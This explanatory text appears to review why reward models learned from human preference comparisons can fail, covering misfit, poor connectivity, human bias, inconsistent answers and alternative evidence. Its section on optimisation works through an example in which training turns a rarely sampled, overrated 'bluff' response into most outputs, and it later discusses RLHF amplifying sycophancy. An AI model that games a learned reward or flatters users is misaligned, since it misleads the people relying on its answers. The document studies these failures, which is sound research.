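The sum runs over all pairs of responses, where *w* is how often people compare *a* with *b*, *p* is the share of answers that favour *a*, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a predicted probability fits the actual one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, every term can reach zero. Otherwise, training fits some pairs less closely in order to fit others better, and frequently compared pairs count most.

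*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a simple check for whether suitable scores exist. In the Bradley–Terry model, the *log-odds* of a choice, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the difference between the two options' scores. These differences sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, so the log-odds must also sum to zero.

Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but often overlook A's advantages. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. Going from A to B to C and back gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero, so no scores fit. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best compromise is:

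| Pair | Share who choose the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores put B first instead of A. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would leave B first, with less statistical uncertainty. If people compared A with B three times as often as each of the other two pairs, training on the same preferences would put A first.

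Pukdee and colleagues measured the error that remains using artificial preferences. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true. When the model was false, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the learner found the best-fitting scores about equally well in both cases.

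When a language model can't represent the true rewards, direct preference optimization settles on a compromise, even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), that compromise depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, and it can reverse preferences or leave the model with a lower average reward than before training.

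In real data, the misfit may be small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. But after a correction for noise, using scores lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. Scores seem adequate for ranking chatbots by overall popularity. They may fit worse for individual responses, which the analysis didn't cover. Pooling different prompts and voters can also create loops, so the votes don't show that inattention is the cause.

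A reward model's scores can fit the comparisons perfectly and still be wrong about quality. If people consistently favor confident wording, the model scores that wording as if it were quality. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate a response's value from such biases, or from how much attention people paid. An even split between two responses may mean that both are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone noticed.

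### Responses that nobody has linked

A learner also needs comparisons that connect the responses with one another. Suppose people compare three red wines with each other and three white wines with each other, but never a red with a white. The learner could then add any number to the scores of all the reds without contradicting any of the answers. More comparisons within each color wouldn't show how the reds score relative to the whites, but repeated comparisons of one red with one white would.

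Pukdee and colleagues define the *connectivity* of a data set as

λ = min over *f* and *g* of (mean squared disagreement on compared pairs) / (variance of *f* − *g* where the model will be used),

where *f* and *g* are any two reward models that the learner considers possible. For the wines, λ is zero, because two models can agree on every compared pair and still disagree about reds and whites. If λ is small but positive, enough comparisons will eventually give the right scores. The bound on the squared error in score differences is proportional to 1/λ, so poor connections make learning slow.

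They tested this on real data by training a linear layer on top of a Llama model with 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets. All the test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Typical score difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, on safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
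| SHP, from Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two sets with low connectivity did worse than the other two, which fits the theory. But the least connected set did slightly better than Anthropic's, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Four data sets are too few to show how much of the difference comes from connectivity.

### Small average errors that optimisation magnifies

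A reward model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still produce a bad language model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "error-regret mismatch". A reward model's average error depends on the responses in the data, but training changes which responses the language model writes. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, training makes that kind common.

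For example, suppose a language model sometimes bluffs, inventing a convincing answer. The reward model scores everything correctly except bluffs, which are worth −10 points but get a score of 10. With the usual penalty and β = 1, reinforcement learning changes each share in proportion to *e*^score:

| Kind of response | True value | Learned score | Share before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
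| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 90% | 26.7% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 9.99% | 8.0% |
| Bluff | −10 | 10 | 0.01% | 65.3% |

Before training, the reward model's average error is only 0.002 points, and it ranks about one random pair in 5,000 incorrectly. After training, almost two thirds of the responses are bluffs, and the average true value drops from 0.1 to −6.4. The penalty didn't prevent this, because a score of 10 multiplies a response's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling.

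Fluri and colleagues proved that if a fixed data source covers every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees good results. But for any error above zero, some realistic data source allows a bad outcome. In the example, bluffs would have to make up less than about one in 1.9 million responses before training to stay below 1% afterwards. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems with the kind of penalty used here.

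The guarantee holds again if the comparisons cover the responses that matter after training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves that, for a cautious learner, the main part of the loss is at most on the order of √(*C*/*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons. The coefficient *C* measures how large the errors can be on pairs that involve the best model's responses, relative to the errors on the collected pairs. If *C* is small, a low error on the collected pairs implies a low error on the pairs that involve the best model's responses.

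*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also bounds the loss in terms of the reward model's error and a coverage factor. The error is bounded if the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore chooses responses to label that cover the path from the model the learned reward would produce to the one the true reward would produce.

In the example, 10,000 random responses from the original model have a 37% chance of containing no bluffs. Ten responses from the optimised model would almost certainly include several. Which model produced the compared responses can therefore matter far more than the number of comparisons, as long as people can recognise a bluff.

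### When people share a mistake

Errors caused by people's biases remain however many comparisons are collected, and people often don't recognise these biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several. People tend to favour longer responses and certain formatting, and the beginning of a response influences them too much. They may also favour *sycophantic* responses, which flatter them or agree with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a reward model trained on unlimited data and traces sycophancy to people's preferences, not to a failure to learn them. More comparisons would therefore make a reward model copy the bias more precisely.

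Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much biased answers cost when they affect only a fraction α of prompts. The learner has to decide between two possible worlds. On the affected prompts, people choose the better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other prompts, the answers are random and the worlds don't differ. If γ is the average value the learner loses by acting as if it were in the wrong world, Gaikwad's lower bound on the loss after *n* comparisons is

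(γ/4) · *e*^(−*n*ακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

If 1% of prompts are affected and ε is 0.1, this is 0.11γ after 1,000 comparisons and almost zero after 10,000. On this account, the bias isn't permanent. Gaikwad also shows that, when an oracle marks the affected prompts, the right world can be found with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(αε²). The lower bound implies a number of the same order, so the oracle doesn't change how the number of comparisons needed grows.

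But Gaikwad's own assumptions lead to a barrier that never goes away. Suppose the affected prompts are medical questions with a cautious and a confident response:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | Cautious | Confident |
| Share of answers for the better response | 60% | 40% |
| Share of answers for the cautious response | 60% | 60% |

The learner sees only the last row, which is the same in both worlds. Gaikwad's calculation treats the two sets of answers as different, as though the learner could see whether each answer favoured the truly better response. The learner can't see this, so it loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds, however many comparisons it has. Marking the medical questions doesn't help, because the learner still can't tell whether people lean towards the better response or away from it.

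Knowing where the bias lies still helps in deciding where to look for other evidence. By the repetition formula, ten independent answers from an expert who is right 90% of the time would identify the world with 95% confidence. But the learner would need a reason to trust the expert, and the comparisons can't provide one.

### Answers that depend on the question

The argument so far assumes that people have a preference and sometimes report it wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers don't reflect a settled preference at all. They draw on decades of research on surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study, Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of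 a 10% death rate, although the facts are the same. If each wording leads to a different answer, collecting more comparisons with one wording only measures the response to that wording more precisely.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined two data sets used in AI alignment. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so this suggests inconsistent people err in a particular direction. These shifts don't prove that the remaining answers are better, because the people removed may also have had different values.

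People can interpret the same question differently even when each of them answers consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Questions can also change what people choose when their goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared routes for a simulated vehicle that gained points for coins and for reaching a goal. They might prefer the route that had collected more points so far, or the one that showed better decisions. Showing people the relevant calculations, or training them, made their choices closely fit either standard. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings. A developer could use these effects to get the kind of answer that the learning method assumes. But when people had to apply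 their training to a new task, they no longer followed one standard, perhaps because they were tired.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone switches their answer. Fifty people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the switches. One person chose a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although that response contained factual errors. These results make people's explanations less trustworthy, but don't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again.

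Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but flipped 11% of the model's preferences. When half the labels were wrong, choosing among up to 64 responses with the reward model was no better than choosing at random, although the scores of the selected responses kept rising.

If fewer than half of the answers are reversed at random, collecting more data can mostly correct the errors. With 30% reversed, an 80% preference appears as 62%, so the learner can still identify the preferred option but needs about six times as many comparisons. More data is less effective when the reversals are concentrated among close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, 40% of one model's preferences changed, compared with 23% when the reversals affected the clearest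 pairs.

### Evidence other than comparisons

Other evidence may settle questions that comparisons can't. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. These prices measure how much an improvement matters, so they can resolve trade-offs between prompts that the order of responses leaves open. The participants said that naming a price took them 6% to 10% longer than choosing between responses.

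| Result | Trained on choices alone | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that the person prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with important cases counting more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row comes from a small test in which two models differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. The other rows come from ordinary training. Using prices hardly changed how often the model produced the preferred response, but it shifted the model's successes from matters of style to cases that people cared about. Nobody paid, so the prices people stated may differ from what they would spend.

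Zhao and colleagues point out that a few numerical answers can help a learner considerably. To get within a constant factor of the best total, the learner needs a number of answers that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. For a thousand strategies, that square is about 100, before constants.

Response times may reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates evidence until it clearly favours one option, which takes less time when the difference in value is large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that reduces to the Bradley–Terry model if the learner ignores the times. For a value difference *d*, with the thresholds for deciding set at 1 and −1, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

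1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*d*)) and tanh(*d*) / *d*.

People choose the better option 98.2% of the time when *d* = 2 and 99.97% of the time when *d* = 4. Choices barely distinguish the two cases, but decisions take about twice as long when *d* = 2. Response times are therefore most useful for measuring large differences, which are hard to estimate from choices alone.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate people's average utility when nobody knows who gave which answer. But *ResponseRank* (2025) acknowledges that the link between response time and preference isn't simple. Someone who overlooks a hidden flaw may choose the worse response quickly, and the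 learner would treat that careless answer as a strong preference.

Demonstrations, in which a person shows what to do, can leave more ambiguity than comparisons. Suppose a traveller takes a ferry that arrives early half the time and late half the time. The traveller may value an early arrival at 2 points and a late one at 0, or value both at 1. The ferry is worth 1 point on average either way, so the traveller would behave the same under both valuations. Asking the traveller to compare an early trip with a late one would distinguish them. The difference matters if the ferry starts arriving early 90% of the time, because it is then worth 1.8 points under the first valuation and 1 under the second.

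Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other doesn't. They also found that most sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest collecting data in several different environments. In the ferry example, demonstrations on routes with different chances of delay would be enough to tell the two travellers apart.

Training on explicit written rules could avoid some of the biases in people's comparisons, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its results as support for this approach. A rule can forbid flattery even if thousands of comparisons favor it, although somebody still has to choose the rules and decide how they apply.

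Another approach keeps the comparisons but corrects for bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of bias and adjusts how rational the learner assumes each answer to be. This improved the learned rewards even when the language model detected bias imperfectly. The correction depends on how the language model identifies bias, and the paper acknowledges that letting the model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism.
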